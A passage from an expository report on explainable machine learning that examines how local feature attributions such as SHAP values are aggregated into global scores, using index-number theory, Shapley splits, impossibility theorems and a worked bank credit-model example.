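The bank then has no satisfactory measure of the population effect. Suppose 80% of applicants had applied online in both years. Retraining would have raised the global score from 2.8 to 4.4, a factor of 1.57. The fixed reference still gives a model effect of 1.25, so the bank would have to attribute the remaining factor of 1.26 to the population, even though the population did not change.

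A reference population also becomes outdated. Lowe thought it safe to assume that the quantities people buy stay similar for about five years, but a bank's applicants may change faster. If almost everybody now applies online, a reference population in which half apply at a branch gives too little weight to the attributions for online applicants.

The bank has an advantage over statistical agencies because it can keep last year's applications and run any later model on them, provided the model still accepts the same features. Agencies can't match a product that appears or disappears between two periods, because it has a price in only one of them. *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (Diewert, 2025) lists this lack of matching and chain drift as the two main problems with scanner data.

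For prices, circularity is more restrictive than this suggests. Diewert shows that an index must be a geometric average of the price ratios with fixed weights if it is circular, positive and continuous, rises with current prices, and passes the tests of identity, proportionality (doubling all current prices doubles the index) and commensurability. If the bank does not require commensurability, it can keep the ordinary average over a fixed population, which also avoids the geometric mean's problem with zeros.

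There is also an impossibility theorem, close to Arrow's, for comparing more than two periods. Van Veelen (2002), in *An impossibility theorem concerning multilateral international comparison of volumes*, wanted to compare the consumption of several countries and noted that the result also applies to years. For the bank, each year has one model and one set of shares. If there are at least three years and two segments, no method of ranking the years by the model's reliance on debt meets all of these conditions:

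- A small enough change in the data does not reverse a strict ranking.
- A year with higher attributions in every segment ranks higher.
- The order of two years depends only on those years' attributions and shares.
- The shares make a difference to the ranking.

Van Veelen shows that, under the other conditions, each year must get a level that depends only on its own attributions and shares. Suppose the same attributions got a lower level with this year's shares than with last year's. Raising all of this year's attributions slightly could then still leave this year's level below last year's, even though debt now matters more in every segment. The level therefore can't depend on the shares. A fixed reference population satisfies the other three conditions and fails only the last, which matters little if the question is about the model alone.

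### Fisher's index and chain drift

Someone who wants both a model effect and a population effect can use Fisher's index, which passes identity, time reversal and the product test. Diewert lists twenty tests, not including circularity, and shows that Fisher's is the only formula that passes all of them. Time reversal and two symmetry conditions alone are enough to determine the formula. The symmetry conditions are that exchanging the two years' shares leaves the model effect unchanged, and that exchanging their attributions leaves the population effect unchanged.

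Let $P$ be the bank's model effect. By the product test, the population effect is $1.1/P$. Now exchange the attributions, so that the new model comes first and the old one second. The score goes from 5 to 2.8, a factor of 0.56. By time reversal and the symmetry in shares, the model effect is now $1/P$, so the population effect is $0.56P$. The population effect must be the same in both cases:

$$\frac{1.1}{P}=0.56P,\qquad P=\sqrt{\frac{1.1}{0.56}}=1.40.$$

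Fisher's index still drifts over longer cycles. Suppose the bank keeps the new model for another year while half of the applicants go back to the branches, then restores the old model the year after. Fisher's model effects for the three steps are 1.40, 1 and 0.80, which multiply to 1.12. Everything is back where it started, but the chained index is 12% too high. Five such cycles would bring it to 1.77.

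The drift shrinks quickly when the changes are small. If retraining had raised the online attribution only from 2 to 2.2, and the online share had risen to just 53%, the same cycle would have produced a drift of about 0.1%. According to Diewert's history, Edgeworth found the general reason in 1923. When prices and quantities change little, both the Laspeyres and the Fisher index are circular to a first approximation. This helps explain why Fisher found his index very nearly circular in practice. A bank that makes small updates can therefore chain Fisher's index with little risk, but one that replaces its model or enters a new market should also compare the start and the end directly.

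Multilateral methods remove the drift by using all periods at once. Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, describes one for quantities. The version for models scores each model on every year's applicants, takes the geometric mean of each model's scores, and divides the new model's mean by the old model's. With only last year and this year, the ratio is Fisher's 1.40. Adding the year when half of the applicants return to the branches gives scores of 4, 2.8 and 4 for the old model and 5, 4.4 and 5 for the new one, and the ratio becomes 1.35.

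This ratio is the same however one chains the years. But adding the extra year changes the figure from the 1.40 that the bank had already reported to 1.35. The method also fails identity for the population. The shares are the same in the first and third years, so the population effect should be 1. But the score has risen by a factor of 1.25, and dividing that by the model effect of 1.35 gives a population effect of 0.93.

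### Splitting the change by addition

The bank may prefer an answer in points to one in ratios. Shapley's formula gives one if we treat the model and the population as two players who together produced the change of 0.4. Retraining adds 1 point if it comes before the change in applicants and 1.6 if it comes after, so its share is 1.3. The change in applicants takes off 1.2 points if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes last, so its share is −0.9. The general formula is

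$$\sum_k \frac{s_k+s'_k}{2}\,(a'_k-a_k)\;+\;\sum_k \frac{a_k+a'_k}{2}\,(s'_k-s_k).$$

The first sum is the model effect and the second is the population effect. In 1920, more than thirty years before Shapley's paper, Bennet published the same split for spending.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, prove that this is the only split that meets five conditions. A variable that makes no difference gets nothing, and the splits of separate functions add up to the split of their sum. Relabelling the variables does not change the split, nor does changing a variable's unit or zero point. Finally, if the function never falls as a variable rises, an increase in that variable never gets a negative amount. The theorem covers any sum of products in which no variable appears twice in the same product, as well as functions that add a separate term for each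 variable. The global score is such a sum if the shares are treated as able to vary separately. The theorem does not cover ratios, for which two natural extensions of Shapley's formula can give different answers.

An additive split doesn't avoid the impossibility. In the cycle that made Fisher's index drift by 12%, the additive model effects are +1.3, 0 and −1. They sum to +0.3 points, although the model and population have both returned to their starting states. The split still passes the time reversal test, and its two parts always add up to the total change.

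Dividing the population effect further among the segments is less reliable. By the formula, the growth of the online segment adds 0.9 points and the decline of the branch segment subtracts 1.8. But we could measure each segment's attributions relative to the average of the two global scores, 4.2. Since the changes in the shares cancel out, the total is still −0.9, but the online segment now contributes −0.36 and the branch segment −0.54. Whether online growth raised or lowered the importance of debt therefore depends on an arbitrary reference level.

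### When every segment moves the other way

A change in the population can outweigh a change in the model and move the global score in the opposite direction. Suppose retraining had raised debt's attribution by half a point in both segments, to 2.5 online and 6.5 in the branches. With 80% of applicants online, the global score would have fallen from 4 to 3.3, even though the model relied more on debt in each segment. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

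Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, study the same problem in business metrics. They use the Shapley value to divide a change in a metric among segments and among the quantities that make it up. Their opening example is the success rate of requests to two data centres, one minute apart. The paper prints a rate of 95% for the first data centre at 10:01, but 45 successes out of 50 requests is 90%. Recomputed from the counts, the figures are:

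| | 10:00 | 10:01 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre 1 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | +10 |
| Data centre 2 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 55 of 100 (55%) | +5 |
| Both | 50 of 70 (71.4%) | 100 of 150 (66.7%) | −4.8 |

Both data centres improved, but the overall rate fell because far more requests went to the one with the lower rate. Bennet's formula, applied to rates instead of attributions, gives +7.6 points for better performance and −12.4 points for the shift in traffic.

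Zhou and colleagues instead treat each count as a separate player. Their formula for ratios, applied to the corrected counts, gives the first data centre +4.8 points. The second gets +42.9 for its additional successes and −52.4 for its additional requests, a total of −9.5. This correctly locates the problem at the second data centre but doesn't show that the centre itself performed better than before.

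The method does well at locating problems. Zhou and colleagues added it to five existing systems for diagnosing faults and tested them on 135 real incidents at a video service. All five became more accurate. The weakest system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.04 to 0.37.

The method is harder to interpret as an explanation of the paradox itself. In a classic case from 1973, six large graduate departments at Berkeley admitted 44.5% of the men who applied and 30.4% of the women, although women had the higher admission rate in four of the six. Zhou and colleagues divide the gap of 14.2 points into +14.5 for the numbers of applicants and −28.7 for the numbers admitted. They conclude that the gap arose because women and men applied to different departments.

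The conclusion is right, but those two totals are weak evidence for it, because they depend heavily on how many people applied (1,835 women and 2,691 men). If the women had applied to departments in the same proportions as the men and been admitted to each at the same rate, there would have been no gap, but the formula would still give +17.0 for applicants and −17.0 for admissions. Bennet's formula separates the causes more clearly. Differences in admission rates within departments favoured women by 3.6 points, and differences in where people applied favoured men by 17.8.

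Even this split detects only population shifts between the chosen segments. If the bank's online applicants include more first-time borrowers than last year, and debt matters more for first-time borrowers, a split by online and branch applicants counts the resulting change in debt's importance as a model effect. The bank can avoid this by running both models on the individual applicants from both years, which makes each applicant a separate segment.

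## Which impossibility results have been proved about explanations themselves?

The theorems so far came from voting and economics and had to be translated into statements about attributions, but researchers have also proved impossibility results directly about explanations. In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) start from the idea that global and local scores should agree. They write that it would be confusing if a loan repayment model treated age as crucial overall but irrelevant for every borrower. They express this idea as two conditions and prove that a single axiomatic importance score cannot meet both.

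### Averages and largest contributions

The score is marginal contribution importance (MCI). Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, designed it for scientists who want to know which genes or proteins are related to a disease. It uses a value $\nu(S)$, which measures how well one can predict the outcome from the features in $S$ and never falls when features are added. A feature's MCI is the largest contribution it makes to any set of other features:

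$$\text{MCI}(i)=\max_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\bigr]$$

Three axioms lead to this formula. A feature's importance must be at least the value lost by removing it from the full set. Removing other features must never raise its importance. The score must be the smallest one that meets these two requirements. If $S$ is any set without feature $i$, and every feature outside $S\cup\{i\}$ is removed, the first axiom gives $i$ an importance of at least $\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)$. By the second axiom, its importance among all the features can't be lower. This holds for every $S$, so the smallest possible score is the maximum of these differences.

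Harel and colleagues require the global value of every set of features to be the average of its values on the individual inputs, and the global importance of every feature to be the average of its local importances. Two inputs and two features are enough to show that MCI can't satisfy both. On one input the features are redundant, so either is worth 1 alone and the pair is also worth 1. On the other input both are needed, so each is worth 0 alone and the pair is worth 1. Averaged over the inputs, each feature is worth ½ alone and the pair is worth 1. The two features always have equal scores:

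| Score of either feature | Redundant | Both needed | Average of local scores | Score from averaged values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value alone | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Value lost if removed | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| MCI | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The first three scores are weighted sums of values, with the same weights for every input, so averaging before or after computing them gives the same result. This is why SAGE meets both conditions. MCI takes a maximum, and the largest contribution comes from a different situation on each input. The mean absolute rule isn't linear either, so it has a similar problem.

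Global MCI can be lower than the average of local MCI but never higher, because an average contribution can't exceed the average of the largest contributions. A feature therefore can't be important overall and irrelevant for every borrower, which makes the theorem less damaging than it sounds.

### Duplicated features

Harel and colleagues trace the inconsistency to the way each score treats information that several features share. Suppose income is worth 4 and debt is worth 3, and the bank adds an exact copy of income to its data:

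| | Income | Copy of income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, before | 4 | | 3 |
| Shapley value, after | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| MCI, before | 4 | | 3 |
| MCI, after | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Under the Shapley value, the copies split the 4 points and debt ranks first, as it did in group A when the bank recorded income twice. MCI doesn't split the credit, because each copy still adds 4 to a set that lacks the other. Its scores add up to 11, although the features together are worth 7. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions whether importance should be additive, since features can interact.

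In an example from Catav and colleagues, an outcome occurs when one feature is true and at least one of two others is also true. The Shapley values are 0.65 for the main feature and 0.15 for each of the others. Adding three copies of the main feature reduces its score to 0.15 and raises the others to 0.18. Similarly, a scientist who measured many proteins related to a suspected biological mechanism would make each of those proteins look less important.

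Elections have the same problem. Suppose one candidate would beat a rival by 4 million votes to 3 million. If a third candidate nearly identical to the first enters and takes half of the 4 million, the rival wins. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed a criterion to rule this out, called independence of clones. If every voter ranks a group of candidates next to one another, removing one of them must not change whether someone from the group wins or, if no one does, which other candidate wins.

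The application to features is this report's own. The mean absolute rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but this doesn't help with SHAP values, which split credit between copies of a feature before aggregation. Even with a local score that doesn't split credit, adding a copy can reverse the ranking of two other features under some aggregation rules. Suppose three of five inputs rank debt above income, so that Borda's rule gives debt 3 points and income 2. If the bank adds rounded income, and every input ranks it directly below income, debt gets 6 points and income gets 7.

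One remedy is to score the copies as a group. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply the Shapley formula to groups of features that can only be added as a unit. In the example, the income group then gets 4 and ranks above debt. A related method, the Owen value, applies the formula between groups and then within them, so each copy gets 2. Naudot and colleagues warn that scores under different groupings are not comparable, because changing the groups changes the game. A group can also score highly either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them are important individually.

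MCI has its own weakness, because it can credit a feature just for making another feature more informative. In an example from Harel and colleagues, smokers chew more gum, and doctors recommend gum to people with earaches. If the data don't record smoking, earache alone doesn't help predict cancer. But a gum chewer without an earache is more likely to be a smoker, so earache does help predict cancer once gum chewing is known. MCI must therefore give earache a positive score. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) rejects MCI's first axiom because the axiom gives importance to features that only help to remove noise from others.

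MCI is also meant for studying the world, not for checking a particular model, and Harel and colleagues prove that duplicated features make it hard to do both with one score. Suppose the data record height in centimetres and in inches, and height fully determines the outcome. One perfect model uses only centimetres and another uses only inches. If a perfect model's scores must match the scores for the data, and features that a model ignores must get zero, then both measures of height get zero for the data, even though height fully determines the outcome. Scores of this kind therefore can't show which features matter for repayment in general, even if the credit model is perfectly accurate. Caraker and colleagues prove a related result about rankings across retrained models.

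### Explanations that guarantee an output

An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the model's output whatever the other features are, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that approves a loan if the applicant meets any of three conditions: being over 20 and borrowing for education, having a credit score above 700, or having more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all three has three abductive explanations: age and purpose, credit score, and bank balance. Someone who saw only the first would not know that the credit score was enough by itself.

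Biradar and colleagues want to merge all the explanations of one decision into a score for each feature. This produces a single row of an attribution table, so it comes before any merging over inputs. They prove that no method can satisfy four requirements together:

- Minimal monotonicity: a feature's score does not fall when it appears in additional explanations, and it stays the same if the explanations containing the feature stay the same.
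- Symmetry: relabelling the features does not change their scores.
- Null feature: a feature that appears in no explanation gets zero.
- Efficiency: the scores for each decision add up to 1.

The proof needs four features. If the only explanation is {1, 2}, features 1 and 2 must get ½ each. If a decision instead has two explanations, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, features 1 and 2 still get ½ each because they appear in the same explanations as before. By the same reasoning, features 3 and 4 also get ½ each, so the scores add up to 2.

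Dividing each row of the bank's table by its total caused a similar conflict, because a feature's share then depended on features that had nothing to do with it. Biradar and colleagues drop the requirement that scores add up to 1 and offer three indices. In another of their examples, a refusal has three explanations: age and credit score; age and bank balance; and bank balance, credit score and purpose. Before any rescaling, the indices are:

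| Index | How it scores a feature | Age | Balance | Credit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | Number of explanations containing it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | Same, but each explanation counts as 1 divided by its size | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Responsibility | 1 divided by the size of its smallest explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Each index is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, but they can give different scores. For the approved applicant, the Holler-Packel index rates age and credit score equally, although the credit score alone guarantees the loan. The other two rate age half as high as credit score.

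Because these scores have no fixed total, averaging them over applicants can give some applicants more influence than others. An applicant's Deegan-Packel scores add up to the number of explanations, so an applicant with ten explanations has ten times the influence of an applicant with one. Dividing by the number of explanations would give everyone equal influence, but it would violate minimal monotonicity.

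*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) connects these indices with measures of voting power. A set of features "wins" if fixing their values guarantees the output, and a feature is important if it is often critical to winning. One such measure, the Shapley-Shubik index, is the Shapley value of this game. Its scores sum to 1, so it must fail one of the other requirements. When {3, 4} joins {1, 2} as an explanation, the scores of features 1 and 2 fall from ½ to ¼, which violates minimal monotonicity. SHAP values instead divide up changes in the expected output, and they can give credit to a feature that appears in no abductive explanation.

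Abductive explanations do have a practical advantage. They revealed bias more often than SHAP when Biradar and colleagues tested both on classifiers built to hide it. The classifiers predicted a defendant's risk score from race on realistic inputs, but used two harmless features instead on inputs that looked artificial, like many of those that SHAP generates. SHAP ranked race first for only 42% of test cases, while the three indices did so for 87% to 95%. The 95%, for the responsibility index, is less impressive than it looks, because features could tie for first place and each harmless feature also came first in about 60% of cases. Computing the indices also requires finding every abductive explanation, which is computationally intractable for most types of model.

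Looking for global explanations directly may be easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that global versions of these sufficient sets have structure that the local versions lack. For example, adding a feature to a larger set helps at least as much as adding it to a smaller one. This structure makes it possible to compute certain global explanations efficiently, with guarantees, even for neural networks, although the corresponding local problem is NP-hard.

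### One counterfactual for everyone

Counterfactual explanations describe what would have led to a different decision. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, propose nine axioms for methods that produce them and identify seven sets of axioms that no method can satisfy. One of these sets is especially relevant to global accounts:

- Every decision has at least one explanation.
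- No explanation is empty.
- Inputs with the same decision have the same explanations.
- An explanation mentions only values that the input actually has.

Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. It chooses the mountains for climbers on mild days and for skiers on freezing days. An explanation shared by both cases could mention only values they have in common, but they have none. The choice of the beach does have a shared explanation, because the classifier makes it only on hot days. Similarly, a bank that refuses some applicants for low income and others for high debt may have no single reason that applies to every refusal.

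Amgoud and Cooper show that the axioms distinguish five types of counterfactual, which make different claims:

| Type | Claim | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Every input with this decision has these values | no |
| Local necessary | Changing all of these values, to anything else, changes this input's decision | no |
| Global sufficient | No input with these values gets this decision | yes |
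| Local sufficient, sceptical | No input with these values gets this decision, and this input has none of them | no |
| Local sufficient, credulous | Giving this input these new values changes its decision | yes |

Global sufficient reasons always exist, but there can be many. The classifier has eight reasons against the beach. Two are "mild" and "freezing", and each of the other six lists a complete combination of temperature and activity.

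Nearly all existing methods produce credulous reasons, which are the least restrictive type and hard to generalise from. For example, when it is freezing, the classifier chooses the cinema if the friend likes reading and the mountains if the friend likes skiing. On a mild day, changing the activity from reading to skiing makes no difference. Counting how often skiing appears in such explanations would not reveal that its effect depends on the temperature.

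### What one attribution can reveal

A global account can be faulty even when the merging is sound, because the local attributions may already lack the information an overseer needs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear. They call a method complete if it has the sum property of SHAP values, and linear if, whenever a model adds up one term per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP values are also linear in this sense.

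Suppose an applicant's attribution for income is +6, and we want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. A coin toss would be right half the time whichever answer is true. Always answering "raise" would be right every time if the score would rise and never if it would fall. With either strategy, the success rates for the two cases add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a sum greater than 1.

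This is because these attributions depend on the model's outputs for people very different from the applicant. If the income term equals 6 at the applicant's income and averages zero over the population, the attribution is +6, whether the term is rising or falling at that point. A model with a rising term and a model with a falling term can therefore give the same attribution, since either term can be adjusted at much higher or lower incomes until its average is zero.

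The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to allow such adjustments, which include neural networks but not linear models. It also concerns the worst case, so attributions could still be informative about the models that training usually produces. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well attributions showed which way the output would move if a feature increased, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as LIME and the gradient (the model's rate of change at the input), sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method was much better than guessing on images.

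Sarpong and Commey conclude from this theorem that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. The gradient isn't complete, for example, but it always shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. If an image model's output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to check whether a ten-pixel watermark affects it. The check would give no false alarms and have a more than 90% chance of detecting an effect. Checking a single feature such as income, by rerunning the model with slightly different values, takes far fewer queries.

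A column of attributions can reveal more than a single attribution. If the model is a sum of one term per feature, plotting each applicant's income attribution against their income traces the shape of the income term. With enough applicants at similar incomes, the plot shows whether the term rises or falls there. The mean absolute rule loses this information by reducing the column to one number.

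## Does a low global score mean the model does not use the feature?

Scientists often use the mean absolute rule to decide which features to examine more closely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list recent examples, including a team that selected the top 20 of 48 variables in a model of physiological age and another that studied the top 4 of 32 in a model of wastewater treatment. An overseer might likewise decide not to examine postcode because its score is low. That would be a mistake if the model relies heavily on postcode for a small group of people, because averaging hides such an effect. It would also be a mistake if the model depends on postcode but the SHAP values for postcode are zero, which is possible.

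### A large effect on a few people

Suppose postcode has an absolute attribution of 10 points for 1% of applicants and zero for everyone else. Its global score is 0.1, so it ranks below a feature with an absolute attribution of 0.2 points for every applicant. But postcode can easily change the loan decision for someone in that 1%, while the other feature rarely changes the decision for anyone.

A low score does limit the size of a hidden effect. The global score averages absolute values, which can't cancel, so a group's average attribution can't exceed the global score divided by the group's share of applicants. With a global score of 0.1, the limit is 1 point for a tenth of applicants, 10 points for a hundredth and 100 points for a thousandth. If the local attributions are right, an overseer who accepts an average effect of up to 2 points on any group of at least 1% of applicants can ignore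 features that score below 0.02.

Lundberg and colleagues found rare effects of this kind in a model of mortality risk. Instead of the usual bar chart, they plotted one dot per person, and many medical tests had a long tail of people with large attributions. The tails always pointed towards higher risk. Out-of-range measurements can make an early death much more likely, but few measurements predict an abnormally long life. The maximum or the range would also reveal such a tail, but would not identify the people in it.

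### Zero attributions for a feature that decides loans

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a model with two features whose data points all lie on a ring. The output clearly varies with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, so no aggregation rule can recover the dependence from these values.

The bank could have the same problem with a model simple enough to check by hand. Suppose applicants with low or high incomes all live in mid-priced postcodes, and applicants with middle incomes live in cheap or expensive ones. Each of these four combinations makes up a quarter of applicants. The scores in brackets are what the model would give to combinations that no applicant has:

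| | Cheap postcode | Mid-priced postcode | Expensive postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | (65) | 50 | (35) |
| Middle income | 45 | (50) | 55 |
| High income | (65) | 50 | (35) |

Among applicants with middle incomes, those in expensive postcodes score 55 and get a loan, and those in cheap postcodes score 45 and don't. To explain a score of 55, interventional SHAP needs the expected score for someone in an expensive postcode whose income is unknown. It draws the income from the whole population, so half the draws give 55 and the other half give 35, for an average of 45. Knowing only the income gives 50, which is also the overall average. The SHAP values are

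$$\phi_{\text{postcode}}=\tfrac12(45-50)+\tfrac12(55-50)=0,$$

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(50-50)+\tfrac12(55-45)=5.$$

The model's scores for nonexistent people exactly cancel the effect of postcode on real applicants' scores. The same happens for the other three combinations, so postcode has a global score of 0 and income has 2.5. This ranking is backwards, because you can work out a real applicant's score from their postcode but not from their income.

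Conditional removal would get this example right, giving postcode 5 points and income none, but it can also credit features that the model ignores.

Nobody seems to know how often such cancellation happens in practice. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) discuss it for a closely related version of SHAP in *Null importance* and know of no evidence that it is frequent. A trained model would produce exact zeros everywhere only by a remarkable coincidence. Partial cancellation, which lowers a score without bringing it to zero, is harder to rule out, because training does little to constrain a model's outputs where there are no data.

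### When a zero can be trusted

Zeros are reliable if they hold for every combination of the values that the features take separately, including combinations that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this set the extended support, which in the bank's example is all nine cells of the table. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the model's output there does not depend on the feature.

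With two features the proof is short. If the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero, the formula rearranges to

$$f(x_1,x_2)=v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)-v(\{1\}),$$

where $v(\{1\})$ depends only on $x_1$ and $v(\{2\})$ only on $x_2$. Suppose this holds for every combination, and average both sides over the population's values of $x_2$. The left side becomes $v(\{1\})$, and the right side becomes a constant minus $v(\{1\})$. So $v(\{1\})$ must be the same for every $x_1$, and the output depends only on $x_2$. The argument fails if the equation holds only for real applicants, because the average also includes combinations that no applicant has. With more features the proof is much harder, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues use Lie algebras for it.

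In practice, scores are small rather than exactly zero. For a model with $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, a feature's score can be computed as its mean absolute SHAP value over the extended distribution, in which each feature varies independently of the others. If that score is at most $\varepsilon$, some function that doesn't use the feature has a mean squared difference from the model of less than $d^2\varepsilon$.

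This guarantee is weak unless the score is tiny. Always predicting ½ gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $0.25/d^2$. For a credit score that runs from 0 to 100, that threshold is a quarter of a point with 10 features and a hundredth of a point with 50. The error is also an average over the extended distribution, so if real combinations make up only 1% of it, their mean squared error could be a hundred times larger.

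Most people estimate SHAP values with KernelSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and Lee that uses weighted linear regression, instead of computing them exactly. No known results show how closely it approximates the true values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem by proving the guarantee for KernelSHAP's own output. The bound becomes $d^2(\varepsilon+\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the gap between the computed values and those KernelSHAP would converge to with unlimited data. Earlier work found this gap to be small.

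Their remedy requires no change to the SHAP software:

1. Take the data table, with one row per applicant and one column per feature.
2. Shuffle each column separately, so that every value stays in its column but moves to a random row.
3. Run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table, using it in place of the original data throughout.
4. Apply the mean absolute rule to the resulting attributions.

In the bank's example, a quarter of the shuffled rows combine a cheap or expensive postcode with a low or high income. Postcode has an absolute SHAP value of 10 in these rows and 0 in the others, so its global score rises from 0 to 2.5.

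### What shuffling costs

That score of 2.5 comes entirely from artificial applicants that shuffling creates. Income also scores 2.5 after shuffling, although it isn't needed to work out any real applicant's score. The remedy therefore makes a low score safer to act on, but a high score no longer shows that a feature matters to any real applicant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the remedy to people who already use SHAP to remove features. They do not recommend it as a first choice, because better methods exist.

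Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, object to all free shuffling because it can produce retired children, or people who finished school before they were born, and a model's output for such people is unreliable. One of their alternatives predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors. They convert each column to a normal distribution before this step and convert it back afterwards, so no value falls outside the range in the data. If the dependence between features follows a Gaussian copula, the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones.

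Restricted shuffling measures only the information a feature doesn't share with the others. Suppose the bank records income twice and its model averages the two columns. Each column predicts the other perfectly, so there are no prediction errors to shuffle and both score zero. An overseer who deleted both would remove income from the model. Raskutti and colleagues use a similar pair of duplicates to show that a feature can add no information about the outcome and still affect the model's output.

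A low score can therefore support different conclusions depending on the method. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish four: the model's output doesn't depend on the feature, the feature carries no information about the outcome, predictions would be just as good without it, and changing it in the real world would not change the outcome. The first is relevant to a ban on using postcode, and the third to a bank that wants to collect less data. *MinShap* (2026) adds that SHAP measures an average contribution, whereas a feature is safe to remove only if it is irrelevant whatever else is known. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat selecting features by global Shapley score as a separate decision that the Shapley axioms alone do not justify.

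### Separate scores for separate groups

Averaging the attributions within each group instead of over everyone is an easy way to find effects on small groups, but it is imperfect because a SHAP value also depends on how the model treats people outside the group.

Suppose the bank scores online applicants on income alone and branch applicants on debt alone. Half of all applicants apply online, and income, debt and channel are independent. Take an online applicant whose debt would add 8 points to their score at a branch. Their debt has no effect on their actual score, but it still gets a SHAP value of ½ × ½ × 8 = 2, because debt becomes known before the channel in half of all orders, and at that point there is a 50% chance that debt counts. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, prove that the same problem affects piecewise linear models generally, which include many neural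 networks.

The error can also make an effect on a small group look smaller than it is. If the model uses postcode only for 1% of people, SHAP splits the effect almost equally between postcode and the feature that identifies those people. An attribution of 10 points to postcode could therefore mean that postcode moves their scores by about 20 points.

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by recomputing the explanations within each group. Its algorithm starts with random groups and explains each person using only the other members of their group as the reference population. It then regroups people so that those with similar features and explanations are together, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. Debt would then correctly get a score of zero for the online applicants.

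In a small artificial example, Meng and colleagues used a patient's age and family history to predict a disease. Age had the larger LIME attribution for almost everyone, so methods that grouped the existing attributions never found a region where family history mattered more, but *CohEx* did. They also tested whether a group's explanation changed when they randomised the model's outputs for people outside the group. On bike rental data, the error was 0.50 for *CohEx* and between 2.5 and 3.6 for the other methods.

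In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) instead look for regions where different explanation methods agree. Methods disagree mainly because they treat interactions and correlated features differently, so the algorithm uses a decision tree to split the data into regions where interactions and correlations matter less. In the bike rental data, the working-day feature contributed only through interactions, so any measure of its individual effect would be close to zero. Splitting the data showed that the feature mattered because people rented bikes at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. After the early morning, temperature also mattered more than year on non-working days, while year dominated on working days. With up to three levels of splits, average disagreement between methods fell to between 2% and 16% of its original level, depending on the model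 and the methods compared.

Within some of these regions the features were nearly uncorrelated, which also helps with false zeros. If features are independent within a region, shuffling them doesn't create impossible people. In the bank's example, splitting applicants by income is enough. Among those with middle incomes, the attributions are correct, at +5 or −5 for postcode and zero for income.

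Regional scores can also miss a feature that the model uses. If the bank splits applicants by channel, channel scores zero in both groups because it doesn't vary within them, even though it determines which formula the model uses. A regional report therefore has to list both the scores and the features that define the regions.

Amoukou and Brunel group people by which features their predictions depend on. Their method, R-LOCO, retrains a model without each feature in turn and records how much worse each prediction becomes. It then clusters people with similar results and averages within each cluster. They tested it on a model that used one pair of features for half the inputs and another pair for the rest. R-LOCO ranked 97% of the features in use among the top two, compared with 41% for SHAP and 53% for LIME. When features interacted, R-LOCO fell to 67%, while SHAP and LIME both scored 44%.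 The test put SHAP at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it counted a feature as in use whenever its coefficient was not zero, and SHAP assigns little importance to a feature whose value is near the average.

Because R-LOCO retrains, it gives low scores to features that other features can replace, such as the bank's duplicate income columns. It can also miss groups in which a feature has opposite effects, because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the direction to fix this.

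### Who chooses the groups?

Checking every possible group is rarely feasible. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 59,048 ways to define a group by requiring some characteristics and excluding others. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2023) presents an algorithm that searches for the group in which a feature's importance differs most from its overall importance. In about half of the tests, groups defined by combinations of sensitive characteristics showed larger differences on new data than groups defined by just one.

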